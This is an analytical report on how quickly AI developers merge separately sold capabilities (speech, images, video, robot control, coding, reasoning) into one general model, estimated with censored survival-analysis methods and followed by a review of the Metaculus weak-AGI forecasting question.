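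OpenAI opened its image generator DALL·E 2 to everyone in September 2022, and GPT-4o gained built-in image output 30 months later, in March 2025. Image output stayed in OpenAI's general-purpose models for even less time than speech had, because GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o five months later and had no built-in image output.

Google also sells its media models separately. As of 9 November 2026, Google Cloud's *Google models* lists Argon alongside separate models for live speech, reading text aloud, images, video and music. One of the image models, Gemini 3 Pro Image, uses reasoning to improve its compositions, which suggests that reasoning and image generation already share weights in that model. However, Google offers it for images rather than for general work.

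Google has gone furthest with Gemini Omni. It launched the first version, Omni Flash, on 19 May 2026 (The Next Web, *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model*, 2026). Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* describes a single model that outputs video and text and accepts up to 131,072 input tokens, one eighth of Argon's limit. Google (2026) promised image and audio output "soon", but almost six months later it still listed only video and text in its description of Omni 1.2 Flash.

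Omni therefore merges text and video generation, but that merger did not reach Google's leading model. *9 demos of Gemini Omni and Gemini 3.5 in action* (Thompson, 2026) presents Omni as the model line for creating media and Gemini 3.5 as the line for long tasks with tools.

Smaller companies have tried to put everything in one network. Luma, a video-generation company, released Uni-1 in March 2026. MPost's *Luma Rolls Out Uni-1, Its First Model Integrating Reasoning And Image Generation* explains that the model represents text and images as one mixed sequence, so it generates both by predicting what comes next. Luma left audio and video for later releases. Meanwhile, its agents, which produce advertising and other media, can use Luma's separate video model, as well as Google's Veo 3 and voices from ElevenLabs.

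Reka, another AI developer, announced a broader model on 5 October 2026. Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) describes a network of 19 billion weights that reads and generates text, images and video, and also outputs robot actions. To make a picture, it works roughly as follows:

1. One stream of the network processes the conversation, including any earlier pictures and videos.
2. A second stream starts from random noise, which will become the new picture.
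3. The two streams share attention, so the new picture can depend on everything said and shown so far.
4. An output component removes some of the noise in each of eight passes, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. A different output component writes text, one token at a time.

In Reka's demonstration, Rho-1 draws a lighthouse, marks it with a box, animates the scene, adds a snowstorm and then explains what changed. Its written reasoning wrongly puts falling snow in the first video too, but its final answer is right. So the model can use these abilities together, but one recorded session doesn't show that it performs as well as separate image or video models. Reka calls Rho-1 a research preview, so it counts as a merger here only if ordinary customers can get access.

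MiniMax's M3, counted as a merger in the previous section, takes images and video as input and can operate a desktop computer. MiniMax still offers separate models for generating video (H3), speech (Speech 2.8) and music (Music 3.0). When the company calls M3 "natively multimodal", it is referring to the model's inputs.

### Robot control

Language and robot control have shared weights in research models for years. In July 2023 Google DeepMind presented RT-2, which took camera images and written instructions and produced robot movements as tokens. Gato had controlled a robot arm in a similar way a year earlier. Google DeepMind followed RT-2 with Gemini Robotics in March 2025, and the company's *Gemini* page still listed that model under "Specialized models" in October 2026.

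Robot control includes at least two abilities that seem to be progressing at different speeds: reasoning about a physical scene, such as working out which object to pick up first, and moving the joints. Argon scored 87 percent on ERQA, a test of the reasoning, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and Google names planning the movements of humanoid robots as a possible use. The score is no evidence that Argon can move a robot's joints, because a model can answer questions about a scene without sending commands to a motor.

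Google offers developers a preview of Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google Cloud describes as a model for spatial reasoning, planning and "robot orchestration". These tasks are closer to directing a robot than to driving its motors. The model already resembles Google's general models, so it is the robotics model most likely to merge into them.

### The cases still open in late 2026

Statisticians call a case censored when the event has not happened by the end of the record, so only a minimum interval is known. The table lists the main censored cases. "General model" means the developer's leading general model at each date. For OpenAI, the interval restarts in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced a model that had both abilities.

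| Case | Apart since | Position when last checked | Minimum so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: speech, general model | Aug 2025, after about 15 months together in GPT-4o | Astra has no audio, 24 Oct 2026 | 14 months |
| OpenAI: image output, general model | Aug 2025, after about 5 months together in GPT-4o | Astra outputs only text, 24 Oct 2026 | 14 months |
| Google: image output, general model | Aug 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Separate image models, 9 Nov 2026 | 14 months |
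| MiniMax: video output, general model | Jan 2025 | Separate video model, Jun 2026 | 16 months |
| Google: video output, general model | May 2025 or earlier, with Veo | Omni and Veo sold beside Argon, 9 Nov 2026 | 17 months |
| Google: robot control, general model | Jul 2023, with RT-2 | Separate robotics models, 9 Nov 2026 | 39 months |

Each of these waits is already more than twice as long as the median for completed same-developer mergers since 2024, which was a little over six months.

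The robot case is the longest and the most doubtful. Ordinary customers could not buy RT-2, so by the strict definition the measured period has not started. Google's video case depends on which model counts as general. If Omni does, Google merged text and video generation after about 12 months. Anthropic has no row because there is no separate Claude model for speech or pictures to measure from.

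Each of these intervals also covers a single developer's models. Other companies have already built some of the combinations into general-purpose models that process sound and images and produce speech.

### What merging costs in performance

The Chinese company Xiaomi released a text model and a multimodal model at the same time, so the two can be roughly compared. The text model, MiMo-V2-Pro, is its flagship for agentic work. The multimodal model, MiMo-V2-Omni, connects image, video and audio components to a shared network and can also use tools.

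Omni scored about a tenth lower than Pro on ClawEval, a test of agentic tasks (54.8 against 61.5), according to the charts in The Decoder's *Xiaomi launches three MiMo AI models to power agents, robots, and voice*. Their scores were nearly the same on PinchBench, another agent test, with 81.2 for Omni and 81.0 for Pro.

The ClawEval gap doesn't show that adding sight and hearing lowered Omni's score, because the two models may also differ in size. Pro has more than a trillion weights and uses 42 billion of them per request, while Xiaomi's announcement, as reported, gives no size for Omni. A smaller model would probably score lower even if it handled only text. Omni did beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on a web-browsing test that involves images, where its ability to process them is useful.

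Alibaba's evidence is more favourable to merging. The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video* reports Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.5-Omni matches the company's text models of the same size on text and vision. Comparing models of the same size is the right test, and this comparison is missing for Xiaomi. But Alibaba had not published the weights, so outsiders could not repeat the test on their own machines.

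The design may also explain why text performance suffered so little. Qwen3.5-Omni has a "thinker" that takes in text, images, sound and video and writes a reply, and a "talker" that turns the thinker's text and internal signals into speech. Both belong to one model, but much of the speech generation uses weights that the thinker doesn't. This limits interference with text and also makes the merger less complete than the single name suggests.

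The merged model did well against specialized speech models. On a difficult set of sentences, Alibaba measured a word error rate of 6.24 percent for the merged model's speech, compared with 8.19 percent for OpenAI's GPT-Audio and 27.70 percent for ElevenLabs. The model could also write a working game from a spoken description and a video clip, which Alibaba says it wasn't specifically trained to do. If these results hold up, a loss of quality from merging is a poor explanation for why larger companies keep speech separate.

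### Response time and serving cost

A voice model has to respond within a fraction of a second, but a reasoning model may need minutes. GPT-Live also processes sound continuously, even while the user pauses. Running a model as large as Astra that way would use a lot of computation on silence. With two models, the large one runs only when there is a hard question.

OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) makes the commercial case for keeping voice in a separate model. The voice layer costs $0.05 a minute, and customers pay separately for the model behind it. OpenAI suggests a model called Luna for high-volume jobs such as scheduling, and Astra for complicated complaints. With a single merged model, the prices of scheduling and complaint calls would be closer, unless the model could use less computing for easy requests.

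Separation also makes upgrades easier. GPT-Live launched in July with GPT-5.5 in the background, and by 10 September customers could pair it with Astra, without OpenAI having to train a new voice model. Under the earlier single-model design, voice users had waited about two years for a new generation.

Reka shares the concern about delay but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that every handoff between models adds waiting time, and that a specialist model sees only a narrow request instead of the whole conversation. OpenAI criticizes the old three-model voice chain for nearly the same reasons. The two companies disagree about whether a handoff is still a problem when the first model can keep talking during it.

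OpenAI has some evidence for its approach. GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1, a single voice model, on a test of natural turn-taking, and it ranked first on a test of spoken customer service when paired with Astra. One customer, the language-teaching company Speak, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80 percent less often than earlier turn-based systems. However, OpenAI selected these results, and the turn-taking gain comes from listening and speaking at once rather than from delegating to another model. A merged model with the same live listening might do as well. Response time and cost are still the best-supported explanation for why speech has stayed separate, because OpenAI gives them as its reasons and its prices are consistent with them.

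### Scarce or dissimilar training data

Speech is awkward to combine with text because the same sentence takes many more tokens as speech than as text, so the two kinds of token run at different rates. When a model produces both at once, they can get out of sync, and the voice then drops words or garbles numbers. Scarce data is not the obstacle for large companies. Xiaomi says it trained its separate speech model on more than 100 million hours of recordings, and Alibaba gives a similar figure for the sound and video used to train Qwen3.5-Omni.

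Alibaba's previous model paired text and audio tokens one for one, while Qwen3.5-Omni adjusts the pairing as it runs. The Decoder reports that the team built this specifically to stop errors in live conversation, so the mismatch between text and audio tokens had caused problems in practice.

For robots, the more likely obstacle is a shortage of data. Developers can collect text, speech and video that people have already produced for other reasons, but to record how a robot's joints move, somebody has to run the robot or a simulation of it. Other kinds of data may not make up for the shortage. Training on text and images alone did not help a small version of Gato with two simulated control tasks, although a much larger model might transfer more of what it learned.

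### Customers who want a narrow model

OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 on the same day as two separate speech models, one that only translates and one that only transcribes. Live transcription costs $0.017 a minute, about a third of the price of GPT-Live's voice layer, so a company that only needs captions for its meetings has no reason to pay for a model that can also hold a conversation.

Google divides the market even more finely. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists separate audio models for live translation, transcription and reading text aloud, and a live speech model with "Extended Thinking". Google Cloud advertises its cheapest speech and image models to customers with very large volumes of requests. The Qwen team also cited demand for cheap bulk work when it split quick answers and reasoning into separate models.

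This kind of separation can last indefinitely, regardless of how technically difficult the capabilities are to merge. Companies will keep selling transcription models even if every general model learns to transcribe. For a forecast, what matters is whether the general model has gained the ability, which can't be inferred from the continued sale of specialist models.

### Access limits on dangerous capabilities

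A developer can restrict a dangerous capability in two ways that look alike from outside. It can train separate weights that are better at the dangerous task and give them only to approved customers. Or it can sell one set of weights in two versions, with safeguards that block certain requests in the public one. In the second case the capabilities have already merged, even though most customers cannot use the restricted one.

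In cybersecurity, Google seems to offer both a specially trained model and a less restricted version of a general one. Its list includes Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, described as "optimized for cyber security", which suggests extra training. It also includes Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive, a version of Argon that only approved defenders can use. The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that trusted defenders would get Argon "without cyber guardrails". This suggests the same weights with fewer restrictions, although Google's descriptions don't establish whether the weights are identical.

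The defenders had access first. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced availability for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October. An outsider who dates a capability by its public release would record the later date, or no date if the public version never offers it.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appear to be another case of one underlying model sold under two names, with stronger safeguards on Fable. If so, counting them as a general model and a specialist would be wrong. Anthropic would have nothing to merge, and general customers would get the missing abilities only when the company relaxed the safeguards.

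Developers also hold back individual features. The Next Web reports that Google withheld speech editing and a mode for creating avatars when it launched Omni Flash. GPT-Live speaks only in preset voices because OpenAI does not want it to imitate real people. OpenAI also had to test the model for risks particular to voice, including emotional reliance, and build safeguards that can steer or stop it mid-sentence. A general model with speech would need the same checks before release, so adding speech could delay its other capabilities.

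## How can a base rate be computed from these cases?

The record since 2024 can give a rough estimate of how likely two capabilities that a developer still sells in separate models are to appear together in one model within a year, provided that the calculation includes the pairs that have not merged. All the estimates below are this report's own calculations from the dates in the record.

### Why the median of completed mergers misleads

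The record has ten completed mergers of text-based capabilities within one developer since 2024. Nine are in the table of recent mergers, and the tenth is computer use at OpenAI. "Text-based" means the model outputs text or commands, which includes image input and computer use but excludes speech and image output.

Two of the dates can now be more exact. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists its V2 coding model on 14 June 2024 and the merged V2.5 on 5 September, 83 days later. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) is dated 16 March, about nine months after the company's first reasoning model. The ten intervals, in months, are 1.1, 2.7, 2.8, 6, 7, 7, 9, 11, 13.3 and 15.

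The median merge interval is seven months, so a new pair has an even chance of merging within seven months only if we assume it will eventually merge. A pair that has been apart for three years has no merge interval yet, so it can't raise the median.

Medical researchers have the same problem with censored cases, such as patients who are still alive when a study ends. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) also counts a case as censored if researchers lose contact with the patient or something else makes further observation impossible. Alibaba's Qwen is like a patient the researchers lost contact with, because the record does not show whether its later generations kept quick answers and reasoning separate.

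Leaving out pairs that have not yet merged can make the base rate much too high. Suppose, as an invented example, that eight pairs merged after a combined 60 months of waiting, and three others have waited a combined 90 months without merging. All eleven pairs together give 8 mergers in 150 months, or 0.053 a month. If that rate stays constant, a pair has a 47 percent chance of merging within a year. Without the three unmerged pairs, the rate is 8 mergers in 60 months, or 0.133 a month, and the chance rises to 80 percent.

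The real record shows a similar effect. The ten text-based mergers and OpenAI's two older mergers of speech and image output took a median of eight months. Including the six open cases raises the median to about 13 months.

### From waiting times to a probability

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the usual way to include open cases. It gives *S(t)*, the share of pairs still apart after *t* months. Each time a merger happens, the forecaster divides the number of mergers, *d*, by the number of pairs that were still apart and under observation just before, *n*. One minus that fraction is the share that got past that point without merging, and multiplying these shares together gives

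$$S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

An open pair counts in *n* for as long as anyone has observed it, and then drops out. The eight cases involving speech, image output, video output and robot control are few enough to work through by hand:

1. Five open pairs drop out at 14, 14, 14, 16 and 17 months. None of them has merged, so *S* stays at 1.
2. At 20 months, OpenAI merged speech and text in GPT-4o. Three pairs were still under observation, so *S* falls to 2/3.
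3. At 30 months, OpenAI added image output to GPT-4o. Two pairs were left, so *S* falls to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.
4. The last pair, robot control at Google, is still open at 39 months, and the estimate stops there.

By this estimate, no pair merges in the first year, a third merge within two years and two thirds within three. The 20 months end at the announcement of GPT-4o, so customers waited somewhat longer.

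The second method assumes that the hazard, the chance of a merger per month for a pair still apart, never changes. The forecaster divides the number of mergers by the total months that all pairs waited, and then converts this rate into a probability:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{mergers}}{\text{months of waiting}}, \qquad P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

This makes better use of a few cases because it counts every month of waiting, but it relies on the strong assumption that a pair that has been apart for three years is as likely to merge next month as one that has been apart for a week. Clark and colleagues show that in medicine the hazard can also change over time, for example rising for leukaemia patients and falling for people recovering from surgery. Here, the chance of a merger may rise as a developer's next base model approaches, or it may fall because the easy pairs merge first, leaving those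 the company prefers to sell separately.

Forecasts of general AI sometimes use the same simplification. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a model in which each calendar year counts as one attempt at building such a system, with the same unknown chance of success every year.

### The base rates

The table gives the chance that a developer merges a pair of capabilities into one model within 12 months of having both. The figures in brackets are 95 percent ranges, calculated as if every case were independent.

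| Capabilities | Merged | Still apart | Months of waiting | Kaplan–Meier | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-based | 10 | 0 | 75 | 80% (44–97) | 80% (54–95) |
| Speech, image, video, robot control | 2 | 6 | 164 | 0% (0–37) | 14% (2–41) |
| All together | 12 | 6 | 239 | 44% (22–69) | 45% (27–65) |

For the text-based pairs, the Kaplan–Meier figure is eight out of ten, because there are no open cases. The rate is 10 mergers in 75 months, or 0.133 a month. The constant-hazard formula fits the early months less well. It predicts that 55 percent of pairs merge in the first six months, but only four of the ten did.

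For speech, images, video and robots, no pair merged in its first year, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate gives a new pair a zero chance of merging within a year. Most open pairs are already older than that. For a pair that has been apart for 14 months, the same method gives a one in three chance of merging in the following year, based on only three pairs. The constant-hazard method gives a 14 percent chance at any age. I would use 14 percent for this group, because a single merger changes the Kaplan–Meier estimate so much.

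The ranges are wide even without accounting for doubts about the dates. They come from exact methods for small counts, because the standard approximation gives an impossible range of 55 to 105 percent for the text-based group. Fay, Brittain and Proschan (2013) warn in *Pointwise confidence intervals for a survival distribution with small samples* that the usual ranges around a Kaplan–Meier estimate can be unreliable when there are few events. *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function* reports that Greenwood's formula, the standard way to calculate those ranges, understates the uncertainty in small samples.

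Each 95 percent range also applies to only one point in time. If ranges are given for six, 12 and 24 months, the chance that at least one of them misses the true value is more than 5 percent. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* reports a simulation with 200 cases per run in which the whole true curve stayed inside the 95 percent limits in only 38.8 percent of runs.

The constant-hazard figures treat the estimated rate as if it were the true one. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, average over the rates that are compatible with the data instead. After *S* events in a total time *T*, their formula for the chance of at least one event in the next *t* is

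$$P = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{t}{T}\right)^{-S}$$

This gives 77 percent for the text-based pairs and 13 percent for the others. Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding one imaginary event to *S* when the observation period was fixed in advance, which raises the figures to 80 and 19 percent. The second figure grows by nearly half because it is based on only two real mergers, while the first changes little because it is based on ten.

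### How much the answer depends on the definitions

The next table repeats the calculation for text-based pairs under other definable choices.

| Change | Kaplan–Meier | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Count a router or a mode in the same app as a merger | 100% | 85% |
| Start DeepSeek's clocks at its first models and previews | 80% | 76% |
| Require parity, accepting developers' claims | 37% | 47% |
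| Require parity on every published comparison | 0% | 15% |
| Use first-anywhere intervals | 100% | 95% |
| Leave out OpenAI | 100% | 89% |
| Leave out any other single developer | 75–78% | 77–81% |
| Add OpenAI's two mergers from before 2024 | 67% | 70% |

Requiring parity makes the largest difference. Four mergers pass if the developers' own claims count. DeepSeek (2024) announced that V2.5 kept the abilities of both its chat and coding models, and the company later made a similar claim for V3.1's reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about level with the company's coding specialist and beat its earlier computer-use models. *Introducing GPT‑5.4* quotes a customer whose success rate on property-tax websites rose to 95 percent, from about 73 to 79 percent with the earlier models.

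It is unclear whether the other six merged models reached parity, so the calculation treats them as censored on the day they merged. Mistral, for example, compares Small 4's chat style and reasoning length with those of its predecessors, which does not establish that its answers are as good. Even DeepSeek's log gives before-and-after scores only for V2.5's general abilities, such as a rise from 68.3 to 76.3 percent on the Arena-Hard test, and lists only the new scores for coding.

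If parity has to hold on every published comparison, only the computer use merger qualifies, and it took more than a year. Much of the fall from 80 to 15 percent therefore reflects what developers choose to publish. A forecaster who needs parity should expect a longer wait than the basic estimate implies, but the record is too poor to estimate how much longer.

All three first-anywhere intervals began on the same day, with o1-preview, so they are close to a single observation and much less reliable than they look.

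OpenAI accounts for half of the text-based mergers and for the three slowest. The constant-hazard figure for OpenAI alone is 71 percent. A forecast about another developer should probably be higher than 80 percent, though the evidence for that is only five mergers from four companies.

The dates matter less. OpenAI's merger of quick answers and reasoning took at most 455 days, and if it took less than a year, the Kaplan–Meier figure would be 90 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) already describes its coding and general reasoning abilities as "together in one model". Dating that merger a month earlier changes the constant-hazard figure by less than half a percentage point and does not change the Kaplan–Meier figure.

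Five mergers in the record, such as computer use at Anthropic, have an interval of zero. Including them raises the Kaplan–Meier figure to 87 percent. This is the right figure for a capability that nobody has released yet, because a developer may put it in a general model from the start. If two capabilities are already in separate models, the interval can't be zero, so the lower figure that excludes these five mergers applies.

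The estimates for speech, images, video and robots stay low under each of the following changes. Leaving out robot control, where the starting date is doubtful, raises the constant-hazard figure from 14 to 17 percent. The figure rises to 27 percent if Google's Gemini Omni and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 count as mergers of capabilities that had been separate for about 12 and nine months, respectively, although neither is its company's leading general model. Leaving out OpenAI leaves no mergers in 86 months of waiting, and the formula that assumes one imaginary event then gives 12 percent.

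These are also chances that a merger happens, which differ from the chance that one model has both capabilities on a given date because a merger can be reversed. For example, OpenAI's leading general model gained image output in March 2025 and lost it in August.

### Mergers are easier to find than failures

The text-based group has no open cases, which is suspicious because the record is built from dated announcements. Developers announce a merger when it happens, but a company that tried to combine two models and gave up has little reason to tell anyone.

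Part of the gap comes from the definition. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for security work. It handles text and is separate from the general model, but only separately approved customers can use it. The time to merge counts from when ordinary customers can get the model, so the count has not started.

Statisticians call a sample right-truncated when it contains only cases whose event has already happened. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of people who fell ill with COVID-19 and died by 5 April 2020. Anyone in that sample who fell ill on 31 March must have died within five days, so the average time to death looks too short. The list of text-based mergers also leaves out recent pairs that are slow to merge.

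Their review describes a correction that works backwards from the longest wait. Eight of the ten text-based pairs began early enough for a 15-month wait to have ended before the record closed, and one waited that long. That leaves 7/8. For the wait of 13.3 months, the fraction is again 7/8. Multiplying the two gives the share that merged within a year:

$$\frac{7}{8} \times \frac{7}{8} \approx 77\%$$

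The correction lowers the figure by only three points, from 80 percent to 77 percent, because most of the pairs began long enough ago for a slow merger to have happened.

No correction can recover pairs that take longer to merge than the whole observation period, about 29 months here. As Seaman and colleagues explain, such data show how waiting times are distributed only among cases that finish within that period. They can't show how many cases never do. If a fifth of text-based pairs never merge, the 77 percent figure falls to 61 percent.

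Suppose the search missed five text-based pairs, each apart for 18 months. There would then be 10 mergers in 165 months, and the one-year chance would be 52 percent. Many companies sell language models, so the search could have missed that many pairs, and I would treat 80 percent as closer to a ceiling than a central estimate.

Researchers in better-funded fields make this mistake too. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* reports that studies of disease delays rarely handled censoring and truncation correctly, and that the resulting errors were large enough to affect later work.

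Hindsight also biases the choice of pairs. Coding and reasoning look like an obvious pair because somebody merged them and announced it. A fair list would have named the pairs in advance and then followed all of them. Sevilla and Erdil consider a related case, in which a researcher starts the record at the first known event. Their rule is that this event should not count, because the choice of starting point guaranteed its inclusion. If GPT-4o's speech is in the record only because its launch was famous, the same reasoning would remove that merger from the count, which halves the estimate for its group to 7 percent.

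Censored cases can also mislead. Clark and colleagues explain that standard methods assume a case that drops out is as likely to have the event later as one that stays under observation. That assumption is doubtful for OpenAI's voice models, because the company has said it deliberately separated conversation from deeper work. It is also doubtful for the parity test, because a developer may be less willing to publish a comparison that its new model would lose.

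### Several mergers can be one event

Three of the ten text-based mergers happened on the same day, with the release of GPT-5.4, which brought a million-token context to OpenAI's reasoning models, took over from the Codex line and added computer use. A delay to that release would have lengthened all three intervals. Mistral Small 4 replaced separate models for reasoning, coding and images, so it could count as three pairs instead of one. By the same method, a model with four capabilities would count as six pairs.

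Developers also copy each other's methods, use similar data and respond to the same competitors. The ranges in the table are too narrow because they are calculated as if the pairs were independent. If the ten pairs carried only as much information as five independent ones, four of which merged within a year, the Kaplan–Meier figure would still be 80 percent, but its range would run from 28 to 99 percent.

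Some intervals also reflect product decisions more than technical delays. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) describes building reasoning into its general model as a "different philosophy" from its competitors'. A base rate includes the effects of both product decisions and technical difficulty, so it is usable if the next developer makes similar decisions, but not if its management has announced a different plan.

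DeepSeek added an experimental vision model to its API on 21 August 2026 and released V4.1-Flash, a general model with built-in vision, on 10 September. The company had described the experimental model as equal to its ordinary one on text, so the two capabilities already shared one set of weights in August. The interval is therefore zero if the experimental model counts as the merged model, and 20 days if only the general release does. Using 20 days would raise the text-based estimate to about 82 percent by either method.

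### Choosing the reference class

A forecaster also has to decide which past cases resemble the new one, for example when estimating whether OpenAI's leading general model will regain speech within a year. This choice can matter more than the arithmetic.

The pair's own history since August 2025 is too short to settle the rate. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2), so the result depends on what counts as an attempt. If a year is one attempt, one year without speech in the main model gives a 33 percent chance of a merger in the next. If each main model is an attempt, OpenAI has made four in 2026 (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra), and assuming six more in the coming year, the chance is 55 percent. Sevilla and Erdil designed their formula to remove this arbitrary choice, and for 14 months without a merger it gives a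 46 percent chance in the coming year.

All three figures are probably too high. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule gives an event that has never happened a 50 percent chance on the first attempt, and recommends taking a lower starting figure from similar past cases or common sense. Sevilla and Erdil give the same warning about using their own version when the observation period is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

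The base rate is 71 percent if computed from OpenAI's text-based mergers, 45 percent from all 18 pairs, and 14 percent from the cases involving speech, images, video and robots. The OpenAI cases match the company in question but not the kind of capability. The set of all pairs is larger, but its 45 percent averages two very different groups, so it is a poor estimate for either.

The 14 percent group fits speech best because its members share the technical features that make speech hard to combine with text, such as a different kind of output, and the commercial reasons for keeping it separate. Choosing this group still relies partly on hindsight, because the division between the two groups became obvious only after one had merged and the other hadn't. The group also has only two completed mergers, both at OpenAI, which reversed both within 15 months.

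For this question I would start at 14 percent and adjust only a little. I would go up because OpenAI has merged speech once before, but down because its current design works well with a separate voice model and lets the company upgrade the two models independently. For a new text-based pair, such as a coding specialist and a general model from the same company, I would start somewhere between 50 and 80 percent, depending on how many unmerged pairs the record has probably missed.

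## How have forecasts that required one unified system turned out?

A base rate for pairs of abilities is harder to use when a forecast requires several abilities at once. The best-known example is the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which a user named Anthony opened on 18 January 2020. About 1,800 people have answered it. It was still open on 26 October 2026, with a median forecast of September 2027. A promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to unify the company's models is a useful comparison because OpenAI could decide for itself what would count as keeping it.

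### Four tests for one system

The original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass:

1. Turing test: reliably pass for a human in conversation, to the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a contest for chatbots.
2. Winograd schemas: score at least 90 percent on a robust set of sentences in which common sense settles what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for instance, the trophy is too big.
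3. SAT mathematics: reach the 75th percentile of human students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of the American college entrance exam. The system has to work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
4. *Montezuma's Revenge*: learn this Atari game from the screen, with the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

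The game is hard for reinforcement learning because points are rare. A player has to make a long series of correct moves before the first reward, so a program that starts with random moves gets almost no feedback.

A "single unified software system" has to pass all four. Under the original rules, either a demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers can settle the question. The answer is the date a qualifying system first became public, even if people only recognise later that it qualified.

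### Which tests have AI systems passed?

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, says three of the four tests have been met. Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* repeats his list and warns that independent confirmation varies by test. The last column below compares his claims with the question's wording.

| Test | Model said to have passed | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
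| Turing test | GPT-4.5 | Whether the trial was as demanding as the Loebner contest |
| Winograd schemas | GPT-3 | Whether it reached 90 percent on a robust set such as Winogrande |
| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 | Whether it worked from page images and had seen fewer than ten exams |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | None | Everything |

Mollick names three different models, so his list doesn't establish that one system can pass even three of the tests. General models from late 2026 probably can, since they are much stronger than GPT-4 at language and mathematics, but this is an inference from other benchmarks.

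The limit on SAT exams may be the most awkward condition. Developers train models on huge collections of web pages, where old exams and practice papers are easy to find, and OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. If judges applied the limit literally, they might have to reject every leading model, however good it is at mathematics.

General models have made progress on games, though the published runs don't match the conditions of the Atari test. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that an enthusiast, CozyBlaze, had Astra, OpenAI's leading model, play through the three-dimensional puzzle game *Portal*. The run took 3,336 tool calls and would have cost $571.18 at API prices. The game stayed paused while Astra thought, and Astra received the player's position as well as screenshots, whereas the Metaculus question allows only visual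 input and counts real-time play. CozyBlaze cautions against treating the run as a benchmark.

*Portal* is a famous game, so Astra may have already known about its puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, is better evidence of learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with software that let it carry forward its own notes, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. On 96 percent of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. These results make it plausible that Astra could learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours, but that still needs to be tested.

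### How the forecast date moved

The median forecast has moved by decades. The Decoder reports that it stood at 2050 in early 2020 and later at October 2042, then fell to 2026 within about a year. The median forecast was 18 October 2025 when somebody opened a play-money betting market called *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* The forecasting question was still open after 18 October passed.

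The table gives later readings, including one from Longterm Wiki's copy of the Metaculus list. The last column is the time from each reading to the median, rounded to the nearest month.

| Reading | Median forecast | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 31 Aug 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 | 20 months |
| Anthony's question page, 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | 24 months |
| Longterm Wiki, 20 Mar 2026 | 11 Apr 2028 | 25 months |
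| Metaculus, 20 Jun 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 | 24 months |
| Metaculus, 26 Oct 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 10 months |

From October 2025 to June 2026, the expected date receded by about a month every month. By late July the median had reached August 2028. A forecaster who believed in a constant hazard would produce exactly this pattern, because each month without success leaves the expected wait unchanged. If *m* is the median wait in months, the hazard is

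$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{m}$$

A wait of 24 months corresponds to a hazard of about 0.029 a month, or a 29 percent chance of success within a year. With the 10-month wait shown in October 2026, that chance rises to about 55 percent. These conversions are approximate because the forecasters' actual distribution has a long tail.

Forecasters became much more optimistic between July and October. The most obvious explanation is OpenAI's release of Astra in September. The median for a stricter Metaculus question about general AI also moved, from February 2033 in June to November 2030 in October. Since both dates moved earlier, forecasters were probably reacting to stronger models in general rather than to news about one Atari game.

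In the October reading, a quarter of the forecast probability also lies before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some of this may come from old forecasts that nobody updated. Some may also come from forecasters who reasonably believe that a qualifying system is already public but that nobody has yet shown that it qualifies.

### How much of the wait is due to merging?

Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) covers only the game and has a stricter speed requirement than the unified question, with less than 30 minutes of learning allowed. On 31 August 2025, its median forecast was 28 February 2026, 415 days earlier than the unified question's median that day. This rough comparison suggests that forecasters expected more than a year to pass between an AI learning the game that quickly and one system meeting all the unified question's conditions.

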